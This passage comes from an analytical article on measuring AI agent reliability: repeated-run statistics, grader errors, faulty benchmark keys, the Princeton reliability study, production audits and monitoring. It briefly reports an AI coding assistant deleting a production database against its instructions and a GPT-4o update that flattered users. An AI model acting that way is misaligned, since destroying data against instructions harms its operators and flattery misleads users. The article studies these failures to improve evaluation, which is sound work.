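The 3 in the rule of three comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.0. Claiming a failure rate under 1% with 95% confidence therefore takes about 300 runs without a failure, and claiming one under 0.1% takes about 3,000. If one run fails, the 1% claim requires about 475 runs in total.

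Money is often not the main obstacle. Ye and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.6 cost $0.63 per run on their general tasks, so 3,000 runs would cost about $1,900.

The bound assumes that the runs are independent and come from a fixed mix of tasks, but independence is easy to violate. Suppose the agent always fails on 2% of request types, and the shop tests 60 types chosen at random, five times each. There is a 30% chance that the sample includes none of the failing types. All 300 runs then succeed, and the shop claims a failure rate under 1% when the true rate is 2%. Testing 300 different types once each would reduce that chance to 0.2%. If runs of the same type tend to share their outcome, it is safer to count the 60 types instead of the 300 runs, which gives a bound of 5%.

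The shop also has to choose the number of runs in advance. If it keeps testing until it sees 300 successes in a row, an agent that fails 1% of the time will reach that streak after about 1,900 runs on average (our arithmetic). If the shop fixes the agent after a failure, it has to restart the count, because the earlier runs tested a different agent.

A clean record also depends on the grader noticing failures. Ye and colleagues gave a language-model grader the full transcript of each run and the source code of their grading program, which checks tool calls against fixed rules. The language model still missed 12 of the 27 safety violations that the rules caught. It missed the same 12 when it also received the service logs, and human reviewers agreed with the rules on all of them. If a grader caught only 15 of every 27 failures, 300 clean runs would support a claim that the failure rate is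 under 1.8%, not under 1%.

Wrongly failing good runs does more damage to pass^k. If a grader rejects 5% of good runs at random, an agent that never fails would get a pass^8 of only 66%.

### Faulty answer keys

More runs reduce random error, but they don't correct a wrong answer key. Cuadron and colleagues (2025) found errors in 24 of the original 50 airline tasks in τ-bench. Some had wrong reference answers and others had ambiguous instructions. Rabanser and colleagues therefore based their main results on the other 26 tasks and compared them with results on all 50.

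All the agents were more accurate on the sound tasks. Their stated confidence also matched their results much better, because a wrong answer key makes an agent that is confident and right look overconfident. But consistency and robustness didn't reliably improve.

An extreme case suggests why. Suppose an agent has a 90% chance on every task, and the 24 faulty keys reject every answer (our arithmetic):

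| | All 50 tasks | 26 sound tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Pass rate | 47% | 90% |
| Pass^5 | 31% | 59% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.81 | 0.64 |

Removing the bad tasks lowers outcome consistency because a task the agent always fails counts as perfectly consistent. Real errors are more varied. An ambiguous instruction, for example, may make results less consistent.

Removing tasks also widens the interval, from about ±10 points on 50 tasks to about ±15 on 26 for the mixed agent with five runs per task. The 26-task figure is still better, because extra runs on the full set would only give a more precise estimate of the wrong quantity.

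### Missing runs

Runs that never finish can bias a result if they aren't a random sample. Khanal and colleagues discovered this in a 19-task pilot before their main study. Three models on free accounts hit the provider's daily request limit after finishing the short tasks but before reaching the long ones. The missing runs inflated the models' pass rates by up to 15%, and the main study used paid access instead.

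Suppose an agent passes 90% of 50 short tasks and 50% of 50 long ones, for an overall pass rate of 70%. If a quota stops the test after 20 long tasks, the agent has 55 successes in 70 runs, or 79%. Repeating the test won't correct this if the quota always runs out at the same point. Running the tasks in random order would spread the missing runs over both lengths. Evaluators can also report the range of possible results by counting the missing runs first as failures and then as successes, which here gives 55% to 85%.

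Khanal and colleagues argue that a model that can't finish a long benchmark because of quotas is itself unreliable. That is reasonable for someone who will use the same free account, but it confuses the agent's reliability with the limits of its payment plan. A customer with paid access would not see those failures.

### Where to put the pass mark

When a run counts as a pass if its score reaches a threshold, the choice of threshold can change which agent looks more reliable. Suppose one agent always scores 0.78, while another scores 0.95 on 80% of its runs and 0.50 on the rest. With a threshold of 0.75, pass^3 is 100% for the first agent and 51% for the second. With a threshold of 0.80, the first agent's pass^3 drops to 0% and the second's is still 51%.

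*Claw-Eval* sets its pass threshold at a score of 0.75. Task completion makes up 80% of the score and recovery from injected faults makes up 20%, but a safety violation reduces the whole score to zero. The main tests injected no faults, so every run without a violation received the full 0.20 for recovery. A run could therefore pass with a completion score of 69% (our arithmetic), so an agent that passes three runs out of three hasn't necessarily finished the task each time.

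Ye and colleagues recalculated their pass^3 ranking of 14 models at other thresholds and compared it with the original using Kendall's correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical. The correlation was at least 0.89 for thresholds between 0.70 and 0.80, so the ranking depends little on the exact threshold in that range. At 0.90 the correlation fell to 0.74, so about 12 of the 91 pairs of models changed order (our arithmetic). The ranking at the higher threshold is more useful to a buyer who needs nearly complete work.

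The model that plays the customer and grades the result can matter more than the threshold. In *Claw-Eval*'s 38 conversation tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 fills both roles. When GPT-5.4 replaced it, Gemini 3.1 Pro's pass^3 fell from 65.8% to 34.2%, and Gemini dropped from second to third of the three agents tested. Since both roles changed at once, it isn't clear whether the customer or the grader was responsible. Repeating the original test would not have revealed the problem, because Gemini's average score there had a standard deviation of only 0.6 points over three trials.

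## Are more capable agents more reliable?

AI agents complete far more benchmark tasks than they did two years ago, but they haven't necessarily become more dependable in other ways, such as getting the same result twice or recognising when they are likely to be wrong. The Princeton study by Rabanser and colleagues, published in final form at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, found that accuracy rose steadily over two years of model releases while reliability improved only a little. That finding needs careful interpretation because some of the study's reliability scores depend partly on accuracy.

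### Fifteen models on two benchmarks

The study covers 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, from Claude 3 Haiku (March 2024) to Gemini 3.5 Flash (May 2026). The agents attempted GAIA's 165 questions and the 26 τ-bench airline tasks that have correct answer keys. Princeton's public tracker has no newer models, and the team had not yet tested Claude Opus 4.8.

Each agent ran every task five times under identical conditions. The researchers then changed the conditions in three ways. They had GPT-4o reword each instruction five times, with typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments, to imitate real users. They changed the format of the data the tools returned, for example from "14:00:00" to "2:00 PM". They also injected faults into 20% of tool calls, though few of these may have reached the agents, as explained earlier. After each task, the agent rated its confidence in its answer from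 0 to 100, and GPT-4o checked the record of the run for broken rules.

The team fixed several errors before the final version. The first preprint scored outcome consistency as zero for any task with mixed results, so its figures for that measure can't be trusted. On GAIA, agents could find the answers in an input file or on websites that host copies of the benchmark. A missing software component also made them fail every spreadsheet task, which would have counted as perfect consistency.

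### How the scores combine

The overall reliability score is the plain average of three others:

$$R = \tfrac{1}{3}\left(R_{\text{consistency}} + R_{\text{predictability}} + R_{\text{robustness}}\right)$$

Consistency averages the scores for outcomes, steps and resources described earlier. Robustness averages three ratios, which compare the agent's accuracy under faults, under changed formats and under reworded instructions with its ordinary accuracy. Predictability is 1 minus the *Brier score*, the average squared gap between the agent's confidence and the result (1 for success, 0 for failure). If the agent is 90% confident, the squared gap is (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 when it succeeds and 0.9² = 0.81 when it fails.

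The agent with the highest overall score in the tracker has 0.82 for consistency, 0.84 for predictability and 0.94 for robustness, which average to 0.87.

Safety has a separate score, equal to 1 minus the product of the share of tasks with a violation and the average severity of those violations. Severity is 0.25, 0.5 or 1, based on the worst violation in the task. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of the overall score because an average would hide rare disasters. They give the example of an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes catastrophic harm the other 1%.

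However, the safety score is an average, and this agent would score 0.99 on it. An agent that commits minor violations in 4% of its tasks and no severe ones would get the same score (our arithmetic). A team worried about disasters should count severe violations directly.

### Small gains overall

The tracker's scores combine both benchmarks. These six agents show the range:

| Accuracy | Overall reliability | Consistency | Predictability | Robustness | Safety |
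|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80.0% | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| 79.0% | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| 74.6% | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| 50.3% | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| 27.6% | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| 16.7% | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.43 | 0.92 | 0.77 |

Over time, overall reliability rose moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were more accurate than their predecessors but no more reliable on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that τ-bench's fixed set of tools makes consistent behaviour easier, while GAIA requires agents to use the open web.

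Princeton's *Benchmark* page for GAIA reports outcome consistency ranging from 0.58 to 0.84. After correcting for the small number of runs, we calculate that two runs of the same question disagree about 10% of the time for the most consistent agents and 26% for the least. Temperature settings may have hidden some progress in consistency, because models without built-in reasoning ran at temperature zero, while reasoning models, which include many of the newer ones, ran at their default settings. The effect may be small, since temperature zero did little to steady the coding agents discussed earlier.

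Most agents scored close to 1 for robustness to faults and changed formats, but rewording the instructions lowered accuracy more. On GAIA, the most sensitive agent kept 66% of its accuracy, while the least sensitive lost none. A slightly different reading of a task can lead to an entirely different web search on GAIA, but on τ-bench it will often lead to the same few tool calls.

Recent models also broke fewer rules on τ-bench. Wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation.

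### Do agents know when they will fail?

*Calibration* measures how well an agent's confidence matches its success rate. A well-calibrated agent succeeds on 80% of the tasks it is 80% sure about. *Discrimination* is the chance that a randomly chosen success had a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen failure. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. A shop that wants to send doubtful refunds to a human needs good discrimination, because calibration alone doesn't identify them.

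Rabanser and colleagues found that calibration improved noticeably in recent models, especially Claude, but discrimination improved only on τ-bench. The most accurate of the 15 agents in the tracker had the lowest discrimination score, 0.54.

Calibration can improve without any gain in self-knowledge. Suppose an agent is always 90% confident, whatever the task:

| Accuracy | Calibration | Predictability | Discrimination |
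|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| 50% | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| 80% | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.50 |

This agent's calibration and predictability scores improve only because its accuracy rises to match its confidence. The same effect probably explains some of the improvement in the study, but it can't explain all of it, because Opus 4.7 was consistently *under*confident on GAIA.

A fairer test is whether an agent's confidence ratings predict success better than its average success rate does. The most accurate agent on GAIA, at 79.2%, scored 0.80 for predictability, but would have scored 0.84 by rating its confidence at 79% every time. Only two of the 15 agents clearly beat the score they would have got on GAIA by always giving their own average success rate (our arithmetic). An agent may not have access to its success rate in advance, but a company that has tested it does.

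### Why weak agents can look consistent

According to Rabanser and colleagues, smaller models are often at least as consistent as larger ones. They suggest that larger models can solve a task in more ways and therefore vary more between runs.

There is a simpler possibility, which is that weak agents score well because they keep failing. The least and most accurate agents on GAIA have the same outcome consistency, but the scores mean very different things (the last three rows are our arithmetic):

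| | 12.9% accuracy | 79.2% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome consistency | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Consistency of action order | 0.55 | 0.61 |
| Two runs of a question disagree | 10% | 10% |
| After a success, the next run fails | 39% | 6% |
| After a failure, the next run succeeds | 6% | 24% |

After answering a question correctly, the weaker agent has a 39% chance of getting it wrong the next time, compared with 6% for the stronger agent. However, the stronger agent's failures are harder to predict, and outcome consistency gives equal weight to changes from right to wrong and from wrong to right.

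Agents with an accuracy near 50% have the most room to vary between runs, so a model family could become less consistent as it improves from poor to average, then more consistent as it becomes good. A flat trend in consistency over time could therefore include old models that consistently fail and new ones that consistently succeed.

### Is reliability just capability under another name?

A perfectly accurate agent is also perfectly consistent, and it can correctly report certainty every time. One might therefore expect reliability to improve automatically as models become more capable, making separate reliability scores unnecessary.

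Rabanser and colleagues reply that this is true only at perfect accuracy. Current agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks, and researchers keep designing harder benchmarks. Below perfect accuracy, two agents with the same accuracy can behave very differently, like the agents with a 60% pass rate described earlier.

The GAIA scores support this reply. Two agents had accuracies of 33.2% and 34.4%, but under injected faults the first kept only 62% of its accuracy and the second kept all of it. Two others, with accuracies of 25.7% and 26.3%, scored 0.72 and 0.58 for predictability.

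The overall score is harder to defend. Across the 15 agents in the tracker, we calculated how closely each score follows accuracy, where a correlation of 1 would be a perfect match:

| Score | Range across agents | Correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Overall reliability | 0.69–0.87 | 0.92 |
| Predictability | 0.43–0.84 | 0.93 |
| Consistency | 0.69–0.84 | 0.54 |
| Robustness | 0.84–0.99 | 0.31 |

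Predictability varies more between agents than the other parts of the reliability score do, so it largely determines their overall ranking. It also follows accuracy almost exactly, so the overall score adds little for anyone who already knows an agent's accuracy. The separate scores for consistency and robustness are more informative.

The scales also make the gains look small. Average robustness is already 0.93, so even perfect robustness would raise the average overall score by only about 0.025. The most accurate agent scores 0.16 higher on overall reliability than the least accurate one. This cuts the distance to a perfect score by about half, from 0.31 to 0.15, though it looks minor beside the 63-point difference in accuracy. The claim that reliability "lags" accuracy therefore depends partly on the scales. The lack of progress in discrimination on GAIA is stronger evidence for that claim,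 because discrimination doesn't rise automatically with accuracy.

### Time horizons at 80% success

Time-horizon estimates are more favourable. The UK AI Security Institute estimated in May 2026 that the 80% horizon was doubling about every four months, which would make it eight times as long in a year. If the hazard is constant, agents' success rate on a job they now complete 80% of the time would rise to 97% over that year (our arithmetic).

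Growth at the 80% level can still be slower than at 50%, as METR's figures for two Claude models released nine months apart show:

| | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Claude Opus 4.5 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 59 minutes | 289 minutes | 4.9 times |
| 80% horizon | 15 minutes | 27 minutes | 1.8 times |

Two models don't make a trend, and Opus 4.5's figures may be noisy.

The growth of the 80% horizon is compatible with the Princeton results because the two measure different things. Under the engineer's definition, an agent that fails less often on the same work is more reliable, so longer horizons count as progress. But they don't show whether the agent fails the same tasks every time or different ones. The Princeton scores are meant to exclude that progress and measure how an agent behaves at a given level of accuracy.

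### Do the rankings change on long tasks?

Khanal and colleagues report that "capability and reliability rankings diverge substantially". They rank models' capability by pass rate on tasks of up to five minutes, and their reliability by pass rate on tasks over two hours. Both pass rates are the success rates of single runs, so the reliability ranking measures capability on longer tasks, not whether a model succeeds every time it repeats a task.

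The rankings on short tasks and on the longest tasks are also fairly similar, and we calculate a correlation of about 0.8 between them. The same four models take the top four places in both, and the same two come last. Khanal and colleagues write that Llama 3.3 70B rises from fifth place to third or fourth, but in their table it ranks seventh on short tasks and sixth on the longest.

A few differences on the longest tasks are too large to be chance. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3 30B scored almost the same on short tasks, at 74.7% and 75.8%. On the longest, Llama scored 54.5% and Qwen 34.3%, and their intervals of ±9.1 points don't overlap. Mistral 24B also pulled clearly ahead of Qwen3 30B. GLM-4.5 Air fell from first place on short tasks to fourth on the longest, where it trailed MiniMax M2.5 by 16 points, more than the margin of error of about 12 points for a difference between two models. Short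 tasks can therefore fail to separate models that differ on long ones, but in no pair in this study was the model that did clearly better on short tasks clearly worse on the longest.

The type of work matters more than these rankings suggest. The last three columns show pass rates on all tasks over 30 minutes.

| Model | All tasks over 120 min | Software | Web research | Documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
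| MiniMax M2.5 | 82.8% | 78.3% | 79.3% | 91.9% |
| GLM-4.5 Air | 66.7% | 77.3% | 50.0% | 90.9% |
| Mistral 24B | 55.6% | 69.7% | 45.5% | 64.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 54.5% | 12.1% | 68.2% | 53.5% |
| Qwen3 30B | 34.3% | 11.6% | 27.3% | 40.9% |

How the agents rank for a user depends on the operational profile, the mix of tasks that user runs. Llama's advantage over Qwen3 30B comes mostly from web research, and the two are equally poor at software. GLM falls behind MiniMax only on web research. Mistral and Llama have nearly the same pass rate on the longest tasks, but a software company would much prefer Mistral, while a research firm would prefer Llama.

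### The same model in a different scaffold

A model's reliability also depends on the program around it, as Devstral-2's very different results in two scaffolds showed earlier. The notepad that Khanal and colleagues tested improved no model's partial-credit score on tasks over 30 minutes, and it also changed the models' ranking. Kimi K2.5 led GLM-4.5 Air 0.85 to 0.76 without the notepad but trailed it 0.71 to 0.73 with it.

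The size of the notepad's effect on any one model is uncertain, because the comparison has no confidence intervals and the 19-task pilot gave different results. In the pilot, the notepad raised Mistral Nemo's score by 0.05 and lowered Llama 3.3 70B's by 0.13. In the full study, it lowered Mistral Nemo's score by 0.06 and Llama 3.3 70B's by 0.03.

Khanal and colleagues conclude that memory scaffolds "universally hurt" on long tasks, but they class the effect as neutral for four of the ten models. Their notepad was also very simple, and other kinds of memory can help a great deal, as raw records of past runs did on the household tasks described earlier.

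The Princeton study used only one scaffold for each benchmark, and Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that other scaffolds could give the same models quite different reliability profiles. They plan to repeat the tests with Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, two widely used coding agents.

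## What can these measures say about agents in production?

A company that wants to use an agent needs to predict how it will perform on the company's own requests, with its own tools and checks on results. A benchmark score measures performance on other tasks, usually with no such checks. Arithmetic can correct for part of this difference, but correcting for the rest requires evidence from agents in use, which is still limited.

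### A different mix of work

The ten models that Khanal and colleagues tested had mean pass rates of 76.3%, 59.8%, 50.5% and 52.1% on their four groups of tasks, from shortest to longest. Weighting these rates by a company's own mix of work, as in the refund shop's calculation earlier, gives a forecast. A help desk with 90% short requests and 10% medium ones should expect

$$0.9 \times 76.3\% + 0.1 \times 59.8\% = 74.7\%$$

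while an even mix of the four groups gives 59.7%. The models are the same in both cases.

The forecast also depends on whether the company counts tasks or hours. Suppose it has 900 short tasks of three minutes each and 100 of the longest tasks, at two and a half hours each. The models would pass about 74% of the tasks, but those tasks would account for only about 56% of the working time (our arithmetic). A company estimating how much labour an agent could save needs the lower figure.

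Reweighting works only if the tasks within a group resemble the company's own. Llama 3.3 70B passed 44.6% of all tasks longer than half an hour but only 12.1% of the software tasks among them, so a forecast based on task length alone would be far too high for a software firm.

The estimate is also less certain when most of the weight falls on one group. For Qwen3 32B, we calculate 59.1% ± 4.5 points for the even mix and 78.7% ± 6.9 points for the help desk. The help desk's margin is wider because its figure depends almost entirely on the 99 short tasks.

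### Checking the result and trying again

Companies can also check an agent's work and let it retry after a failure. With a perfect checker and three attempts per task, an agent with a 60% pass rate succeeds on 94% of tasks (1 − 0.4³) if its failures are random, but on only 60% if it always fails the same tasks. To find out whether retries are worth paying for, a company would therefore need to run each task several times and not rely on the pass rate alone.

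Real checkers make mistakes, so the table also includes one that accepts every correct result but has a 10% chance of accepting each wrong one. We calculated its figures ourselves.

| Agent and checker, up to three attempts | Correct result | Wrong result accepted | Left for a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% chance on every task, perfect checker | 94% | 0% | 6% |
| 60% chance on every task, imperfect checker | 89% | 6% | 5% |
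| Always solves the same 60%, perfect checker | 60% | 0% | 40% |
| Always solves the same 60%, imperfect checker | 60% | 11% | 29% |

With a single attempt, the imperfect checker would accept a wrong result on 4% of tasks. In the bottom row, retries raise that to 11% without solving any more tasks, because each new attempt at a task the agent cannot solve is another chance for the checker to accept a wrong result.

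If the checker is itself a language model, it may make mistakes on the same tasks as the agent. Pan, Hong and Xie cite experiments in which agents built on the same model tended to fail together, which makes it wrong to multiply their error rates. If an agent fails on 10% of tasks and its checker misses 10% of failures, a wrong result gets through on 1% of tasks. That rises to 6% if the checker misses 60% of the particular errors this agent makes.

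### Splitting a long task

The claim by Khanal and colleagues that splitting a long task restores short-task reliability, discussed earlier, comes from dividing the chance that all n segments succeed by the chance that the first n − 1 succeed:

$$\frac{p^n}{p^{n-1}} = p$$

This is the chance that the last segment succeeds once all the others have. It equals p regardless of the number of segments, so the formula includes no penalty for splitting a task further. The chance that the whole task succeeds is $p^n$, which for DeepSeek V3 and four segments was 74.5%, compared with 79.8% without splitting. For splitting alone to match the unsplit rate, each segment would need a success rate of at least 94.5%, instead of 92.9% (our arithmetic).

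With a perfect check and one retry per segment, the earlier figure of 98% falls to 86% if half of the failures come from segments that the agent always fails, and back to 74.5% if all of them do (our arithmetic).

Checks between segments can also catch errors before a run ends. In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, agents seldom recovered after their first error, and Mittal argues that a monitor of final results can't detect the problem until the run has failed. A cheap check partway through would at least let the operator stop the run and save the cost of the remaining steps.

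### How teams run agents

Companies seldom publish their agents' failure rates, but some have described how they keep their agents reliable. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 teams with agents in production or pilot use and surveyed 306 people who build agents. The main results cover 86 of the surveyed systems, all in production or pilot use between April and November 2025.

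Most of these agents had little freedom. In the survey, 68% took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 47% took fewer than five. Of the 20 teams interviewed, 16 gave the agent a fixed sequence of tasks. One agent that prepares insurance approvals always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews medical necessity, then identifies risks. It handles each task by itself but can't change the order.

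People also did much of the checking. In the survey, 74% of teams relied on human evaluation, and 15 of the 20 interviewed teams had no benchmark of their own. Instead, they compared live versions and used expert review and users' comments. Some teams could not quickly find out whether the agent was right. The insurance team, for example, learned of errors through financial losses or delays to patients' approvals.

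A pass rate from a long unsupervised run doesn't describe a system in which a reviewer checks the agent's work. The company cares about how often the agent and reviewer together let an error through, but a benchmark tests only the agent.

The percentages are rough. Every question was optional, and only 31 teams answered the evaluation question, so the 74% would have a margin of error of about 15 points even in a random sample (our arithmetic). Many respondents came from the researchers' professional networks, and the 86 teams included none that had abandoned their agents. Agents have also improved since 2025, so teams may now allow them more steps. The interviews are better evidence of why teams restrict agents than of how many do.

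### Interruptions are not failures

Providers can count how often users interrupt an agent while it works. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on millions of interactions, including sessions with its coding agent, Claude Code. New users interrupted the agent in about 5% of turns and experienced users in about 9%. The interruption rate is probably a poor measure of failure, because it would imply that the agent works worse for experienced users.

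This is probably because the two groups supervise differently. New users usually approve each action in advance, so they have less reason to interrupt, while users who let the agent run have to step in when something goes wrong. New users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for users with 750 sessions of experience.

Many interruptions are unrelated to errors. Claude itself classified the reasons for a sample of 500,000 interruptions. Users were supplying missing context or corrections in 32% of cases, and the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17%. But in 19% (our sum), the user already had enough help, wanted to do the next step personally, or had changed the requirements.

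Among Anthropic's own staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while success on their hardest tasks doubled. The fall is encouraging because success also rose. On its own, it could mean that people were watching less closely. If an agent makes a mistake in 10% of turns and attentive users catch 80% of those mistakes, they intervene in 8% of turns. If they watch only half the time, they intervene in 4%, even though the agent makes just as many mistakes.

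Reverted code changes are just as hard to interpret. Developers revert good changes when plans change, and bugs that nobody has found stay in the code.

### What the logs leave out

Suppose a shop receives 1,000 refund requests in a month, and staff handle the 200 most awkward ones and leave the other 800 to the agent.

| What happens | Requests |
|---|---|
| The agent decides correctly | 720 |
| The agent decides wrongly and the customer complains | 30 |
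| The agent decides wrongly and nobody notices | 30 |
| The customer gives up partway through | 20 |
| Staff handle the request; the agent would have got half of these wrong | 200 |

An agent handled 800 of 1,000 requests and failed on 10% of them, but the complaint log shows only 30 failures, or just under 4%. If the manager trusts the 4% and gives the agent the other 200 requests as well, its overall failure rate rises to 18%, although the agent hasn't changed.

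A random audit would reveal the unnoticed failures. Some of the teams that Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues interviewed had a language model rate its confidence in each response, then had experts review the doubtful responses and a random sample of the rest. Without the random sample, experts would never see the mistakes that the model rated with confidence. For the shop, checking a random 200 of the 800 requests would estimate the failure rate to within about 4 percentage points, as long as the sample includes conversations that customers abandoned.

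An audit of past runs doesn't cover work that the agent never received. To learn how the agent would handle the 200 requests that went to staff, the shop would have to run it on copies of them, without letting it pay anyone, and compare its decisions with the staff's. A benchmark has an advantage over a log here because it can include tasks that users don't yet trust an agent to do.

### Quality losses that tests missed

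Providers test their models before every release, but their own reports show that these tests can miss faults. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three server faults during August and early September 2025. One fault initially sent 0.8% of requests for the model Sonnet 4 to the wrong type of server. The share reached 16% in the worst hour, after a routine change in how Anthropic distributed traffic. About 30% of the Claude Code users active in that period had at least one message misrouted.

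A benchmark average is a poor way to detect a fault like this. If it had caused 0.8% of runs to fail, the pass rate would have dropped by less than a point, and repeated evaluations of the same coding agent typically vary by 1.5 points. The harm was also uneven, because once a request had gone to the wrong server, the user's next messages tended to go there too. A few people were badly affected while most noticed nothing. Anthropic says its evaluations missed the problem partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations they needed to see.

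Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* covers a different set of problems, from March and April 2026. The company had lowered the default amount of reasoning to make the agent faster. Then a bug began deleting the agent's earlier reasoning on every turn, but only in sessions that had been idle for over an hour. Finally, a new instruction limited the agent to 25 words between tool calls. Weeks of internal testing had found no harm from it, but one evaluation in a broader set later showed a 3% drop.

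None of these changes affected the model available through Anthropic's API, so a benchmark of the model would not have detected them. Anthropic also failed to catch the idle-session bug through code reviews, automated tests and its own daily use. A typical benchmark would miss this bug even when run on the finished product, because no run pauses for an hour.

Live trials can miss problems too. In 2025, an update made the chat model GPT-4o flatter its users. OpenAI reported that its offline evaluations of the update had generally looked good before release, and that the small group of users who tried it in a live trial had seemed to like it. GPT-4o was not an agent, but a company that judges a refund agent by customer ratings could make the same mistake, since customers will like an agent that approves every refund.

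User complaints prompted the investigation in both of Anthropic's cases. Quality losses that users don't notice rarely lead to a published report, so these accounts can't show how often quality drops.

### Running the same test again

A reliability figure also goes out of date when the agent's environment changes. Pan, Hong and Xie describe a maintenance assistant that retrieves an outdated procedure and presents it as current, and a technician follows it, even though the search tool and the model both worked as designed. Upgrading the model can also cause problems. Some teams interviewed by Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues kept old models running alongside new ones because an upgrade could break prompts and workflows written for the old model.

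Rabanser and colleagues therefore recommend repeating evaluations over time, and Anthropic said after the 2025 faults that it would run quality tests continuously on its production systems. Using the same tasks each time removes one source of variation. It also helps to run them both with saved copies of the tools' data and with the live tools:

| Saved data | Live tools | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
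| Score falls | Score falls | The model, the scaffold or its settings changed |
| Score steady | Score falls | A tool or outside data changed |
| Score steady | Score steady | No change large enough to detect |

Frequent testing produces false alarms. If a weekly test has a 5% chance of raising an alarm when nothing has changed, there is a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. Setting the alarm at three standard deviations below the usual score reduces that to 7%. But if the standard deviation is 1.5 points, a lasting drop of 3 points would take about six weeks to detect on average. Averaging four evaluations each week, with the alarm set at three standard deviations of that average, gives an 84% chance of detecting the drop in the first week (our arithmetic).

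A fixed test can't detect harm from notes and files the agent has accumulated if every run starts with an empty memory. Its tasks also stay the same while customers' requests change, so the company has to use recent traffic to update the task weights and sometimes the tasks themselves.

### Rare and severe failures

An agent can have an excellent average and still be too dangerous to use. Suppose agent A fails on 10% of requests, and each failure costs $5 of staff time. Agent B fails on only 2%, also at $5 each, but once in 10,000 requests it deletes a database, at a cost of $50,000. Agent A's failures cost $0.50 per request and agent B's cost $5.10. In a test of 1,000 runs, there is a 90% chance that the deletion never happens, in which case agent B looks better on every measure.

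The example is plausible. Rabanser and colleagues cite a 2025 incident in which Replit's coding assistant deleted a production database even though its instructions forbade it.

More testing is a slow way to rule out such events. By the rule of three, showing that the rate is below one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 runs without one. Rabanser and colleagues mention aviation's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. Confirming that by testing alone would take three billion hours without such an error.

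Engineers can look for severe failures more efficiently by making conditions worse on purpose, such as by corrupting inputs or injecting errors. Pan, Hong and Xie recommend both this and studying past incidents to identify what can go wrong. Neither method by itself shows how often failures happen in production, because the tests use worse conditions than usual and incident reports don't count the runs that went well. For example, Air Canada's chatbot gave a customer false information about bereavement fares, but that case alone doesn't show how often the chatbot made this mistake.

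It is often easier to remove the agent's ability to do the damage. Of the teams that Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues interviewed, one let its agent write bug reports without touching the live system, and others required the agent's changes to pass fixed checks in an isolated copy first. In a sample of nearly a million tool calls by Anthropic's customers, Claude classified only 0.8% as irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. That is still about 8,000 actions, and it makes sense to require a person's approval for actions like these.

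### How reliable does an agent need to be?

Rabanser and colleagues argue that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but unacceptable without supervision. A simple calculation shows why. Suppose a correct refund decision saves the shop $4 of staff time. A reviewer, if there is one, costs $1 per request and catches 90% of wrong decisions, which staff then redo at no saving. The shop comes out ahead only above these success rates (our arithmetic):

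| Cost of a wrong decision that gets through | Without review | With review |
|---|---|---|
| $40 | 91% | 63% |
| $400 | 99% | 93% |
| $4,000 | 99.9% | 99.3% |

An agent that is right 90% of the time therefore pays for itself only when errors cost the least and a reviewer checks its work. Review makes the biggest difference when errors are fairly cheap. When a single error costs a thousand times what a correct decision saves, the agent loses money even if the reviewer misses only one error in ten.

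The table's figures also depend on reviewers staying alert. Pan, Hong and Xie list automation bias, people's tendency to accept what a machine suggests, among the causes of failure. If the reviewer catches only half of the wrong decisions, the figure in the middle row rises from 93% to 98.5%. An organization can measure what share of errors its reviewers catch by slipping known errors into their queue, which may be as useful as another benchmark run.

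### Do the scores predict failures in use?

For reliability scores to guide deployment, agents with higher scores should fail less in use. The papers that propose the scores don't show this. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that companies require minimum scores before moving an agent from trial to production, and Khanal and colleagues advise choosing models by their results on tasks of the relevant length. Neither paper supports its advice with failure rates from deployed agents. The Replit case and similar incidents don't provide this evidence either, because nobody had published reliability scores for those agents beforehand.

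*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* attributes the gap between benchmarks and production to task length, arguing that production jobs need about ten times as many dependent steps. Its data come from synthetic tasks. The production survey suggests that most agents take at most ten steps before a person intervenes. A long job can contain many such stretches, so both could be true, but an explanation based on a hundred unsupervised steps fits few of the surveyed systems.

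A direct test would score several agents first, then assign real requests to them at random and have people audit a random sample of the results without knowing which agent produced them. It would need many agents, because with 15, the number in the Princeton study, any correlation below about 0.5 could be chance. The overall reliability score also follows accuracy so closely that it would be hard to show it predicts anything accuracy doesn't.

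A single company could find out sooner whether repeated runs predict failures in production by comparing types of request instead of agents. A shop with 200 types of request could test its agent ten times on each before launch, then audit the same types in production. If the types with mixed test results fail more often in production than those with perfect records, the tests help predict which of its customers' requests the agent will get wrong. The shop could then send the types with mixed results to its staff.
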